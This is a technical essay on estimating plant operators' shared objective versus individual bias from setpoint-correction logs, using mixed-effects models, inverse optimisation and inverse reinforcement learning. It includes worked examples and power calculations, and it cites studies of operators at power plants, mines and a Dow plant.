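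Fitting the model to the chosen setpoint as well as to the correction would expose this. When an operator makes no correction, the recommendation counts as the chosen setpoint. Chatbot training can have a similar feedback loop when raters judge new answers from the partly trained model. PEBS avoids this loop because it uses a fixed set of past ratings, so its results give no evidence about a controller that keeps learning from the operators it influences.

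### Twelve operators with long records

PEBS uses 1,394 raters to estimate how much people differ. Raj proves that with *J* raters, estimating the spread of slopes raises the squared error to at most 1 + *c*/*J* times the ideal, plus a term that shrinks quickly as *J* grows. His bound on *c* is never below about 21, so with twelve operators the guarantee would allow at least 2.8 times the ideal error. The bound is very cautious, and in his simulations with 100 raters the actual penalty was about 4%. But these results don't support relying on a spread estimated from twelve people.

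Operators do leave longer records than raters, though. PRISM raters gave between 6 and 144 ratings each, while an operator with thirty shifts of four corrections has made 120. By Raj's variance estimates, and relative to how much people differ from one another, one shift at the invented plant determines an operator's offset about as well as four ratings determine a rater's, and five shifts about as well as twenty ratings. Individual offsets should therefore be usable after a handful of shifts, even though the plant has far too few operators to estimate how reliability varies with experience or how many camps exist.

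### Predicting operators and finding the shared objective

A model that predicts each user's preferences better is directly useful for an image generator, which can give each user different pictures, but a column has only one setpoint at a time. Liu and colleagues ask whether an analyst should estimate an average preference, a subgroup's, an individual's or some robust combination. The accuracy of individual predictions cannot settle that question. The gains for PEBS and for personal weights show that people differ, but they do not show that the differences are errors that should be removed.

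Only a modest part of this work carries over to a plant. The analyst should estimate offsets first, and add a response multiplier, separate scatter for each operator, or camps of operators only if they improve predictions in °C or a plot of the operators clearly shows a need for them. Reliability scores based on agreement with the majority do not show which operators are right, because the majority may share a bias.

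## Moving from corrections to an objective

An engineer cannot infer what operators are trying to achieve just from knowing that they raise a setpoint by 1 °C on average. The operators may want a hotter process than the controller's objective specifies. They may want the same temperature but give less weight to the energy needed to reach it. Or they may share the controller's objective on both points but believe that the thermometer reads 1 °C too high.

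Each explanation calls for a different repair: a new target, a new weight on energy, or a calibration check. They also predict different corrections when conditions change. If the price of energy triples, a controller that weighs energy heavily will recommend much lower temperatures, and operators who care less about energy will make larger corrections. Operators who distrust the thermometer will still add 1 °C. Adding 1 °C to every recommendation is therefore safe only while conditions stay as they were when the operators made the corrections.

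### Inferring an objective from decisions

Ordinary optimisation finds the best decision for a given objective and set of limits, while inverse optimisation starts from the decisions. As Chan, Mahmood and Zhu explain in *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a review of the field, the analyst writes a "forward" model of how people decide, leaves some of its parameters unknown, and looks for the values that make the observed decisions optimal or nearly so. Early methods required a perfect fit, but later ones penalise misfit, which suits a correction log because the same operator enters different values in the same recorded conditions.

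Gupta and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Decision-Making Models*, argue that the method suits chemical engineering, noting that plant operators' strategies are poorly documented and hard to explain even to fellow operators. Their version minimises the weighted squared differences between the observed decisions and the model's optimal ones, and it can estimate unknown limits as well as the objective. Their case studies cover risk preferences and bargaining, not operators.

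Inverse reinforcement learning also infers an objective, but from sequences of decisions in which each action changes the situation for the next. The objective is a reward, a number for every combination of situation and action, and the expert tries to maximize the total over time. Running a column is sequential, since a setpoint entered now can affect purity for the rest of the shift. But a single decision is enough to show the main difficulty.

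### Different targets or different weights

Suppose the invented plant also has a reactor, and each operator chooses its temperature setpoint *s* by minimising

(*s* − *q*)² + 2*wps*

Here *q* is the operator's target, *p* is the price of energy (1 at the usual price), and *w* is the weight the operator puts on energy. The first part grows as the temperature moves away from the target. The second grows with temperature because a hotter reactor uses more energy. Setting the derivative, 2(*s* − *q*) + 2*wp*, to zero gives the best choice:

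*s* = *q* − *wp*

The target is therefore the temperature the operator would choose if energy were free, and *w* is the number of degrees the operator gives up at the usual price.

At *p* = 1, operator 10 chooses 79.5 °C and operator 11 chooses 80.5 °C. They may have different targets, 80 and 81 °C, and the same weight of 0.5, or the same target, 81 °C, and different weights, 1.5 and 0.5. Many other combinations fit, because operator 10's choice only requires that *q* − *w* be 79.5. Another thousand shifts at the same price would give precise averages for both operators but wouldn't help distinguish between these explanations.

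A period at *p* = 3 can tell them apart.

| Explanation | Operator | *q* (°C) | *w* | Choice at *p* = 1 (°C) | Choice at *p* = 3 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different targets | 10 | 80 | 0.5 | 79.5 | 78.5 |
| Different targets | 11 | 81 | 0.5 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| Different weights | 10 | 81 | 1.5 | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| Different weights | 11 | 81 | 0.5 | 80.5 | 79.5 |

Operator 11 makes the same choices whether the two operators differ in their targets or in their weights, so only operator 10's choices can distinguish the two cases. A quick check is the gap between the operators, which stays at 1.0 °C if their targets differ and widens to 3.0 °C if their weights differ.

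The prices need to be far apart to estimate *w* precisely. Suppose an operator works five shifts at each price, with the same variability as on the invented column, so that each average has a standard error of about 0.38 °C. Dividing the difference between the averages by the difference in price gives *w* with a standard error of 0.27 if the prices are 1 and 3. If they are 1 and 1.2, the standard error is 2.7, far too large to tell a weight of 0.5 from one of 1.5.

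Operators also have to know the price. An operator who never sees it might choose 79.5 °C in both periods, and the fitted weight would be zero however much they dislike wasting energy. If energy is expensive mainly in cold weather, the model needs a term for the weather, or the fit will attribute the effect of cold to price.

### Which part is shared

To separate the shared objective from individual differences, the analyst can split both parameters into a common value and a personal deviation: *q* = *Q* + *a* and *w* = *W* + *b*. The operator's choice becomes

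setpoint = (*Q* + *a*) − (*W* + *b*) · *p* + *e*

This is the earlier mixed-effects model with operator-specific slopes, using price in place of feed. In lme4 it is `setpoint ~ price + (price | operator) + (1 | shift)`. The intercept estimates *Q*, and the coefficient on price estimates −*W*. The response variable is the setpoint rather than the correction because the controller's own recommendation probably also falls when energy gets more expensive.

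For the two invented operators, taking simple averages, the explanations give different shared objectives.

| Explanation | *Q* (°C) | *W* | Personal part | Shared choice at *p* = 1 (°C) | Shared choice at *p* = 3 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different targets | 80.5 | 0.5 | Target, ±0.5 °C | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| Different weights | 81.0 | 1.0 | Weight, ±0.5 | 80.0 | 78.0 |

A controller that follows the shared part would choose 80.0 °C at the usual price, whichever explanation the analyst adopts. At the higher price, adopting the wrong explanation would put the reactor 1 °C away from the best temperature under the shared objective.

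If the operators' weights differ, their offsets are no longer constant. For example, Operator 10 is 0.5 °C below the average at the usual price and 1.5 °C below it at *p* = 3. *Q* and *W* include any bias that all the operators share, as the common mean does.

### Beliefs that look like preferences

Varying the price does not separate the temperature an operator wants from the error they believe the thermometer has. If an operator believes that it reads *t* °C too high, the choice becomes *s* = *q* + *t* − *wp*, and the log determines only the sum *q* + *t*. An operator who wants 81 °C and trusts the thermometer makes the same choices at every price as one who wants 80 °C and thinks it reads 1 °C high.

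Beliefs about energy use cause a similar problem. An operator who thinks each degree takes *k* times as much energy as it really does will choose *s* = *q* − *wkp*, so the log determines only the product *wk*. An operator who overestimates the reactor's energy use therefore looks the same as one who cares more about saving energy. Showing operators the actual energy use of each setpoint might separate the two, because a mistaken belief should then fade.

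### Choices at a limit

A limit can make an objective impossible to identify even when prices vary. If the invented reactor is not allowed to run below 79 °C, operator 10 will choose 79.0 °C at *p* = 3 under either explanation.

In *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026) study this problem for linear objectives and limits. They prove that the best decision is then almost always a corner of the permitted region, and that a range of objectives makes the same corner best. Suppose feed to a unit earns money and steam costs money, and the unit has a maximum feed and a minimum steam flow. An operator who runs at both limits could place any positive value on feed and any positive cost on steam.

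Repeating the observation does not narrow that range. With *K* noisy observations of one decision, Ahmadi and colleagues' estimate of the decision has an expected error of at most 2σ/√*K*, where σ measures the noise. More observations therefore improve the estimate, but the set of objectives compatible with the true decision stays the same size. Their method reports a set of objectives instead of picking one. Since plants often run right beside a limit, many corrections are likely to reveal little about the weights behind them.

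### Two experts with one reward

In sequential problems, varying the environment serves the same purpose as varying prices. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when two experts are enough. In their setting, an environment has a finite set of states and actions, and a table *T* of the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. The expert usually takes the actions with the best long-run reward but sometimes takes others, so the frequency of each action gives information about the rewards.

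One expert is never enough if the reward can take any form. Let π(*a*|*s*) be the probability that the expert takes action *a* in state *s*. For any number *v*(*s*) that the analyst cares to assign to each state, the reward

*r*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′)

explains the behaviour perfectly. The sum runs over the possible next states *s*′, γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the expert values later rewards, and λ sets how much variety the expert keeps. With |*S*| states, there are |*S*| numbers the data cannot determine. The reason is that an analyst can shift reward between the present and the future without changing which actions are best.

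Suppose a second expert has the same reward but works in an environment with different transition probabilities. Each expert's behaviour gives a formula for *r*, and the two formulas must agree for every state and action. This gives a set of linear equations with 2|*S*| unknowns, one *v* per state for each expert. Adding the same constant to every reward never changes behaviour, so the equations always leave at least one unknown undetermined. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to that constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2|*S*| − 1. For each action, the matrix has a block of rows containing *I* − γ₁*T*¹ and *I* − γ₂*T*², where *I* is the identity matrix and the superscripts mark the two environments.

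In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states, the rank was 35 every time, as the condition requires. On a simulated grid of 100 squares, changing how often moves went astray was enough. Giving the experts different discount factors in the same environment also worked. Operators may differ in this way too, with one thinking ahead only to the end of the shift and another to next week's production. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers experts who share a reward but have unknown discount factors. With enough experts, only a small set of discount factors remained compatible with their behaviour.

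Rolland and colleagues note that one expert in a changing environment provides the same information as two experts, provided the reward stays fixed and the expert adapts. An operator who runs a column before and after its reboiler is cleaned might be such an expert. Assuming a fixed reward is riskier over longer periods. In *Handling Non-Stationary Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2020) studied the historical operation of Lake Como and had to extend their method because the operation's aims changed over decades.

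The rank condition also assumes that the analyst knows each expert's exact action probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that meeting the condition can be insufficient with a finite log. In their example, the true reward favours one of two states. Actions have no effect in the first environment and a very small effect in the second. The rank condition holds, yet a reward with the opposite sign, favouring the wrong state, fits both experts almost perfectly. Following that reward in a third environment, where actions matter, gives very poor results. They therefore replace the yes-or-no rank test with a measure of how much the environments differ. Prices of 1 and 1.2 at the invented reactor likewise identify the weight in principle, but not with a log of realistic length.

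Data from less skilled operators may also help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) proves that watching suboptimal agents alongside an optimal one can greatly reduce the number of rewards that fit the observed behavior. To use this result, the analyst would first have to know which operator is optimal, which is part of what the analysis is meant to find out.

### Feed quality and weather

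Operators respond to many conditions they cannot control. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, not on the action or the rest of the state. Weather and the quality of feed from a supplier are clear examples. They prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable, an unrestricted reward cannot be identified, even up to a constant, from any number of experts. This holds even if the variable behaves differently in each expert's environment.

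If the analyst adds a bonus to the reward for every hour of cold weather, the best actions stay the same because no operator can make the weather colder. No correction could therefore show whether the bonus belongs in the reward.

That ambiguity is harmless for a controller that only chooses setpoints, but it matters when managers use the inferred objective for other decisions. If operators cannot change the feed, their corrections do not show how much bad feed costs the plant, so the inferred objective is a poor guide to whether the plant should pay more for a better supply.

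Rolland and colleagues also show when an ambiguous reward is enough to produce the best behaviour in a new environment. Any reward that fits the observed experts will do so if observing an expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. In a grid with wind as an exogenous variable, four experts who faced different wind patterns revealed as much about the reward as any larger number. The recovered reward was wrong but still produced the right behaviour under a new wind pattern. This is a reason for a plant to collect corrections across a wide range of weather and feed, even if the full objective can't be recovered.

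### Restricting the objective to a few features

The impossibility result applies to a reward that may take any value in any state. An analyst can avoid it by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few chosen features, such as purity, steam and throughput, so that only the weights are unknown.

Rolland and colleagues tested this on a 400-state model of a company that decides how much to invest as outside factors change its productivity. With an unrestricted reward and two experts, the matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 required. They then limited the reward to three features: sales, existing capital and new investment. The enlarged matrix had the required rank of 803, and the method recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1.

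The formula for the invented reactor has the same kind of restriction. It contains only a target and a weight, so two prices are enough to determine both.

The restriction helps only if the list of features is right. In *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models of expert decision*, for example, Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) simulated a planner who allocates 15 products to three facilities to maximise total return, but never makes more than five products at one facility. Given 500 simulated plans, a model that allowed for such rules assigned a weight of 48.8 to total return and 1.0 to each of two irrelevant aims. It also assigned a large weight to the five-product rule at every facility. Without the rules, all three aims received a weight of 1.0, so the results no longer distinguished the planner's real aim from the irrelevant ones.

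Operators have rules of this kind too. If everyone leaves the reactor alone while another unit starts up, and the model has no term for that, the fit can only explain the inactivity by adjusting the weights on energy and temperature. A poor fit to held-out decisions is a useful warning of a missing rule. Holani and colleagues found that the model without rules predicted badly when the rule strongly affected the plans.

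### What Dow's planners were trying to achieve

*Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (Dixit, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies inverse optimisation to real decisions at a Dow Chemical Company plant. The plant makes eight products in a fixed order on one production unit, and planners decide how long to make each one. These are planning decisions rather than setpoint corrections, but the problem is similar because the researchers knew the plant's constraints and had to infer how the planners balanced competing aims.

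They had 70 historical plans, each covering 200 time periods. They trained the models on 50 plans and tested them on the other 20, repeating this with five random splits. After interviewing a planner, they wrote the objective as a weighted sum of seven costs. One was the cost of holding stock. Four were penalties for stock above or below its desired range at the start or end of a production run. The last two penalised production cycles of the wrong length and gaps in production.

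The method chooses the weights *c* that minimise

Σ [cost of the planner's plan − cost of the best possible plan] + λ · (sum of the weights)

with both costs calculated using *c*. The difference in brackets is the suboptimality loss, and it is zero if the planner's plan is already the best one under those weights. The second part discourages unnecessary weights. Setting every weight to zero would make the whole expression zero, so the method has to rule that out. Because there are far too many possible plans to compare, the algorithm tries some weights, looks for a plan that beats the planner's under them, adds it to the comparison and repeats.

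Dixit and colleagues measured the root-mean-square error between actual and predicted stock levels, in production batches. A model with only the holding cost had the largest error and predicted much less stock than the planners kept. The error fell with five costs and again with all seven. Letting the weights vary over the planning period, and then between products, reduced it further. Predictions were worse for later periods, which planners expected to revise anyway.

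The weights were less reliable than the predictions. The researchers turned the weights into 11 hypotheses, and an expert planner confirmed nine. One confirmed hypothesis was that planners do not directly consider holding costs, which had a weight of zero.

The two failures are relevant to reading correction logs. The seven-cost model gave more weight to low stock at the end of a production run than at the start, but the planner said the start matters more, if anything. The order reversed when the researchers let the weights vary over time, so the original result came from the form of the model. The model also gave production gaps only a moderate penalty, as if planners weighed them against stock levels, but the planner said they almost never create gaps on purpose. The historical plans contained a few short gaps, perhaps for unrecorded outside reasons, and the model could match them only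 by treating gaps as acceptable.

Dixit and colleagues are similarly cautious about differences between products. A large penalty for running short of one product may mean that planners consider it important, or that the forecasts regularly underestimate demand for it.

Several people schedule the plant, but Dixit and colleagues assume that they all have the same objective and treat their plans as one person's. If one planner likes to keep more stock than the others, the fitted weights will mix that habit with everyone else's aims, and one planner's agreement with the results cannot show that the others have the same aims. A hierarchical version would add a personal deviation for each planner, as some models of raters do. It would need the planner's name on every plan and several plans from each person. If five planners had written equal numbers of the 70 plans, there would be 14 plans from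 each to estimate seven weights.

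## How much data is needed to tell a shared objective from individual bias

The amount of data needed depends on how much operators really differ, and nobody seems to have published that figure for setpoint corrections. The closest measurements are of fuel and energy use.

### Fuel use at five power plants

Bushnell and Wolfram measured each plant's heat rate, the fuel energy it burns per unit of electricity. They fitted this equation to hourly data from each plant:

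log(heat rate) = operator effect + effects of output, change in output, temperature and recent starts + scatter

The analysis also included terms for the time of day and the generating unit. It used output predicted from statewide electricity demand so that equipment faults would not distort the results. At Plant B, this changed the coefficient on output only slightly, from −0.121 to −0.119.

| Plant | Record of who was on duty | Operator effects | Hourly observations | Gap between best and worst | *F* |
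|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (coal) | Log that operators sign | 11 | 7,578 | Over 3% | 2.23 |
| B (gas) | Planned schedule with individual codes | 16 | 33,490 | 1.9% | 3.90 |
| C, D and E (gas, some oil) | Schedule of four crews | 4 each | 15,339 to 28,790 | 0.2% or less | 0.11 to 0.42 |

The *F* statistic compares the spread of the operators' estimates with the spread expected from chance, so it should be near 1 if all the operators are alike. Chance would produce a value as high as Plant A's about 1% of the time and a value as high as Plant B's less than 0.01% of the time.

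Ranking operators takes more data than showing that they differ. At Plant A, where each operator logged 120 to 780 hours in a year, only four did clearly better than the worst one. At Plant B, with three years of data, eight of the other fifteen operators did clearly better than the worst.

Fuel use depends on everything an operator does, not just the corrections. In coal plants, for example, operators use steam jets to blow soot off the boiler tubes, and the timing affects efficiency. Two operators could therefore burn different amounts of fuel with identical setpoints, or the same amount with different ones.

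One operator's fuel use may partly reflect a colleague's actions. Bushnell and Wolfram describe an English coal plant that in 1995 began paying bonuses to shifts that beat the others on efficiency. Some operators then blew no soot during their own shift, leaving it all to the next operator, and managers eventually dropped the scheme. Corrections can also carry over between shifts, because each operator inherits the previous operator's setpoint and its effects on the process.

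### Why the gap between best and worst is misleading

The gap between the highest and lowest operator offsets grows with the number of operators, even if the analyst measures every offset perfectly. If offsets follow a normal distribution, the gap averages 2.1 standard deviations among four people, 3.3 among twelve and 3.5 among sixteen. At the invented plant, where operator offsets have a standard deviation of 0.8 °C, the highest and lowest of the twelve offsets would typically be 2.6 °C apart.

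Luck widens the gap further, because the operator with the best estimate has probably had some good luck and the one with the worst some bad luck. If every operator had an equally long record, about 1 − 1/*F* of the variance in the estimates would reflect real differences between operators, which is 55% at Plant A and 74% at Plant B. Partial pooling would give each operator's own data this same weight, reducing the expected gap between the operators with the best and worst estimates to about 1.7% at Plant A and 1.4% at Plant B. The estimated standard deviations between operators are roughly 0.7% and 0.5%. These figures are approximate because the real records were unequal in length.

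Bushnell and Wolfram calculate that Plant A would save about $3.5 million a year if every operator matched the best one. They use the best operator's estimate without adjusting it, so the figure is probably too high.

### Missing and wrong names

Operators at Plant A left the log unsigned for 33% of all hours, and for 24% of the hours when the plant was producing power. Bushnell and Wolfram estimated a separate effect for the unsigned hours and excluded that effect from the test for differences between operators. This wastes data but does little other harm, unless operators forget to sign mainly on difficult nights.

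Wrong names do more damage than missing ones. Suppose 20% of shifts at the invented plant are logged under a randomly chosen colleague's name. The average under each name then mixes that operator's corrections with other people's, so the standard deviation of the offsets appears to be 0.63 °C instead of 0.8 °C. The apparent operator variance falls from 0.64 to 0.39, and the other 0.25 is counted as variation between shifts. Plant B's record may contain such errors because it listed who was scheduled to work, and some operators may have swapped shifts.

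Crew labels also dilute differences by averaging several people. If each label at Plants C, D and E covered three people who differed as much as the operators at Plant B, the four labels would still typically span about 0.55%. The largest gap Bushnell and Wolfram found was 0.2%, with a standard error of 0.19%, so averaging probably does not fully explain the small gap. Operators may have moved between crews, which would dilute the differences further. Managers at the company that owned all three plants believed its optimisation software greatly reduced or even eliminated operator effects. Plant B installed optimisation software partway through the study with no detectable change in its operator effects, but only nine operators worked there both before and after the installation.

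### Mines and mineral plants

Studies elsewhere in heavy industry also find that operators differ. Pietila and Haavisto grouped data from a mineral processing plant by the operator on duty and found statistically significant differences in most of the process variables. *Data-based skill evaluation of human operators in process industry* (Haavisto and Remes, 2010) compared five groups of operators running the same mineral process and found that their performance varied notably, although all had some experience with it.

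Oskouei and Awuah-Offei (2014), in *Statistical Methods for Evaluating the Effect of Operators on Energy Efficiency*, studied a dragline, a very large excavator that strips the ground above a coal seam. Of the thirteen people who operated it in one month, the five with enough hours to compare differed clearly in energy efficiency. *A method for data-driven evaluation of operator impact on energy efficiency* (2015) linked those differences mainly to how high operators dumped each load and where they engaged the bucket, and found payload among the least likely causes. But on hydraulic shovels, payload was the main cause. Aluko and Awuah-Offei (2025), in *Using Telemetry to Assess Operator Effects on Hydraulic Shovel Energy Efficiency*, estimate that the least efficient operator could improve by 11% by matching the best operator's payload. A habit that distinguishes operators on one machine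 may therefore not matter on another.

The dragline study probably overstates the certainty of its results, because its tests treat every digging cycle as independent even though cycles in the same shift share ground and weather. Bushnell and Wolfram allowed for correlation within each day. These studies show that particular operators differed, which is much easier to establish than what operators in general have in common.

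### The standard error of the common mean

After the analyst removes the effects of process state, the average of all the corrections equals the common mean plus the average offset, the average shift effect and the average residual. If these are independent, their variances add, and averaging *n* independent values divides their variance by *n*. When every operator has the same number of shifts and corrections, this gives

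variance of the common mean = operator variance/operators + shift variance/shifts + residual variance/corrections

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) uses the same kind of sum, dividing each source of error by the number of models, templates or formats averaged.

Suppose the invented plant has half a year of data in which each of the twelve operators worked 30 console shifts and made four corrections per shift. With the variance components from the mixed-effects model, and crew effects still at zero, the variance is

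0.64/12 + 0.36/360 + 1.44/1,440 = 0.0533 + 0.0010 + 0.0010 = 0.0553

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.235 °C. The small number of operators accounts for 96% of the variance, and a longer log does not reduce that part.

The table compares this log with three others. Its last column gives the power, the chance that a test at the 5% level detects a true common mean of +0.5 °C.

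| Log at the invented plant | Operators | Shifts | Corrections | Standard error (°C) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 12 | 60 | 240 | 0.256 | 43% |
| Half a year | 12 | 360 | 1,440 | 0.235 | 49% |
| One year | 12 | 720 | 2,880 | 0.233 | 50% |
| Half a year, more operators | 24 | 360 | 1,440 | 0.169 | 81% |

Doubling the length of the log reduces the standard error of the estimated common mean by only 0.002 °C, while dividing the same 360 shifts among 24 operators reduces it by 0.066 °C. One month of data estimates the common mean nearly as precisely as a year of data.

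Treating all 1,440 corrections as independent would give a standard error of 0.041 °C, nearly six times too small. The half-year log determines the common mean about as precisely as one correction from each of 44 operators would. However long it runs, a log from twelve operators can't determine the mean more precisely than 46 such corrections would.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the same error in AI evaluation, using datasets that record who gave each rating. They resampled real ratings to build artificial datasets, then tested whether they could detect that one simulated model was better than another. In one method, the same resampled raters judged every conversation. In the other, the researchers drew raters separately for each conversation, which ignores what one person's ratings have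 in common. With 5,000 ratings of chatbot safety, the *p*-value for accuracy was 0.045 when they kept track of raters and 0.019 when they did not. On a set of toxicity ratings, keeping raters together in batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result on accuracy from 500 to 2,500. They recommend collecting ratings from more people per item.

Experimental psychologists face the same choice between more people and more measurements per person. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* considers studies in which a sample of people responds to a sample of stimuli, such as words. If the sample of stimuli stays the same, power usually approaches a maximum below 100% as the number of people grows. At the invented plant, the fixed sample is the twelve operators, so the power to detect +0.5 °C cannot exceed about 51%, however many corrections each one logs.

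When the total number of measurements is fixed, spreading them over more people is usually better. *How Many Participants?* simulated smaller experiments from a large study of word recognition and found that power rose steeply between about 10 and 30 participants for nearly every effect. But *Power contours* (2021) shows that the number of trials per person matters most when each person's responses vary a lot compared with the differences between people. At the invented plant, that condition holds only for very short records. The error variance of an operator's average is 0.72 after one shift, slightly more than the operator variance of 0.64, but only 0.144 after five.

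An analyst usually cannot double the number of operators at a plant. A sister plant with a similar column could supply logs from another twelve, but its equipment and practices may differ, and two plants are too few to estimate how much such plants usually vary.

### Present operators and future operators

The standard error of 0.235 °C applies to the average correction across all operators the plant might employ under similar hiring and training. The twelve present operators are a sample of them, and another twelve would have a different average.

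If only the twelve present operators matter, their offsets are part of the quantity being estimated, not a source of error. The first term of the formula then disappears, leaving √(0.001 + 0.001), or 0.045 °C. If the estimated common mean is +0.5 °C, the 95% interval is about +0.41 to +0.59 °C for the present operators and −0.02 to +1.02 °C for operators in general. The log is therefore clear evidence that the present operators want a higher temperature on average, but there is some doubt about whether their successors would.

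Treating operators as fixed effects describes only the present staff. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* explains that fixed-effect estimates apply only to the groups in the data. Random effects also allow predictions for new groups, because the model estimates the distribution the groups come from.

A real plant often needs something in between, because some of its staff will leave. The table shows how the standard error depends on what the analyst wants to predict from the half-year log.

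| Average to predict | Standard error (°C) |
|---|---|
| The present twelve operators | 0.045 |
| Next year's twelve, if four known operators leave and four new ones replace them | 0.16 |
| Operators in general | 0.235 |
| Twelve entirely new operators | 0.33 |
| One new operator | 0.83 |

If the plant will retune the controller every few months, it is reasonable to estimate the objective for the present staff only. An objective that is supposed to hold for any operator needs the wider interval. Even that interval does not account for a bias that all operators share, which no sample size can remove.

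### Detecting one operator's habit

Longer logs help much more with individual offsets, because the relevant sample is the operator's own shifts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.0 °C between two operators at the invented plant, an analyst needs about 12 shifts from each, with four corrections per shift. For a difference of 0.5 °C, the analyst needs about 46 shifts from each, or roughly nine months at the console.

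Twelve operators form 66 pairs, and testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about three false differences even if all the operators were identical. Oskouei and Awuah-Offei give a similar warning about comparing dragline operators in pairs. Partial pooling reduces the problem.

A strong habit in a few people is easier to find. Suppose ten operators at the invented plant accept the recommendation on average and two want it 3.0 °C higher. The common mean is +0.5 °C, just as it would be if all twelve wanted +0.5 °C. After five shifts each, an operator's average has a standard error of 0.38 °C, so the two unusual operators would stand out in a simple plot. A month of data can therefore show that an apparent consensus comes from two people, even though a year is too short to estimate the common mean precisely.

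### What four crews add

The calculations so far assume that crews have no routines of their own. Suppose instead that crew effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. With four crews, the variance of the common mean gains another term:

0.25/4 + 0.0553 = 0.1178

The standard error rises from 0.235 to 0.343 °C. Crew effects vary less than operator effects, but they contribute more uncertainty because there are only four crews, compared with twelve operators.

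The loss of power is even larger than this suggests, because with fixed crews the common mean is effectively an average of four crew averages, and it is hard to estimate variability from four values. The 95% interval therefore extends 3.2 standard errors (about 1.1 °C) either way instead of 2.2. The power to detect a common mean of +0.5 °C falls from 49% to about 18%.

Adding crews would reduce the standard error more than adding operators to the existing crews. With 24 operators, the standard error is 0.30 °C if they work in four crews of six and 0.24 °C if they work in eight crews of three.

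With four crews, the software often estimates the crew variance as zero, which may lead an analyst to drop the crew effect. If the true standard deviation between crews is 0.5 °C, a model without crews will typically give a standard error of about 0.27 °C, because it treats three members of the same crew as independent. For the present twelve operators in their present crews, the standard error is 0.045 °C with or without the crew effect.

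### How well the data show the spread

All these figures depend on standard deviations that a real plant would have to estimate. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, gives the usual formula for the 95% interval around a standard deviation from *N* values. Each end of the interval is

estimate × √((*N* − 1)/χ²)

where χ² is the 97.5th percentile of a chi-square distribution with *N* − 1 degrees of freedom for the lower end, and the 2.5th percentile for the upper end. With four values the percentiles are 9.35 and 0.216, so the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate. With twelve values the range is 0.71 to 1.7 times the estimate.

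If the estimate for the invented plant's operators is 0.8 °C, the interval runs from about 0.57 to 1.36 °C. If the estimate for the four crews is 0.5 °C, it runs from 0.28 to 1.9 °C. Both calculations treat each offset or routine as known exactly, so the real intervals are wider. The crews' interval is much wider because each crew's average also contains its members' offsets.

This uncertainty also affects the power calculation. If crew effects are zero and the true standard deviation between operators is 0.57 °C, the half-year log has about a 75% chance of detecting a common mean of +0.5 °C. If the standard deviation is 1.36 °C, the chance is about 20%. With only twelve operators, the standard deviation is too uncertain to justify quoting a single power of 49%.

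Recording the wrong operator for some shifts makes the estimate of the common mean look more precise than it is. With 20% of the shifts mislabelled, the model would give a standard error of about 0.19 °C. The true standard error would still be 0.235 °C, because mislabelling does not change how much operators differ.

Oberpriller and colleagues recommend designing studies with at least eight groups. In their simulations, the number of groups strongly affected the rate of false positives, while the total number of observations had less effect on power. They caution that adding groups also added observations, so they could not fully separate the two. Having few groups is less of a problem when estimating effects that are the same in every group. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects* describes simulations in which estimates of these effects were generally no more biased with three groups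 than with five, although estimates of the variance between groups were worse.

### Discounting repeated corrections

The usual discount for corrections that share a shift effect is the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*

where *m* is the number of corrections per shift and *ρ* is the correlation that the shift effect creates between them, which is 0.2 at the invented plant. Dividing the number of corrections by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent ones.

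With four corrections per shift, the design effect is 1.6, so an operator's 120 corrections are equivalent to 75 independent ones. At 20 corrections per shift, the design effect would be 4.8, and 600 corrections would be equivalent to only 125 independent ones. A single shift is equivalent to at most 1/*ρ*, or five, independent corrections, however many the operator makes.

Even a small correlation within groups can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the groups are large. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of how chatbots yield to false medical claims, checked an automated judge against human raters on 480 items, about 48 for each medical question. A correlation of only 0.05 between items on the same question gives a design effect of 3.35, so the 480 items carry about as much information as 143 independent ones. If a dragline operator completed 300 cycles in a shift with the same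 correlation, the design effect would be about 16, so tests that treat cycles as independent can give extremely small *p*-values.

This discount applies to one operator's average and does not account for the limited number of operators. An analyst who divides 1,440 by 1.6 and treats the result as 900 independent corrections will therefore still badly underestimate the standard error of the common mean.

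### Responses to feed and rare conditions

Estimating the average response to feed rate also requires the feed rate to vary. Suppose the operators' slopes at the invented plant have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C per t/h, and the feed rate changes only between shifts. If the feed rate has a standard deviation of 3 t/h, the average slope can be estimated from the half-year log with a standard error of 0.033 °C per t/h, and the chance of detecting a shared response of 0.1 °C per t/h is about 80%. If the feed rate has a standard deviation of only 1 t/h, the standard error rises to 0.053 °C per t/h and the chance falls to about 40%.

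The variation in slopes between operators is harder to estimate than the average slope. In simulations by Oberpriller and colleagues, estimates of the variance in slopes were still biased with eight groups, and were more biased than estimates of the variance in the groups' overall levels. An analyst with twelve operators can probably estimate a shared response to feed, but should be cautious about saying how much individual operators depart from it.

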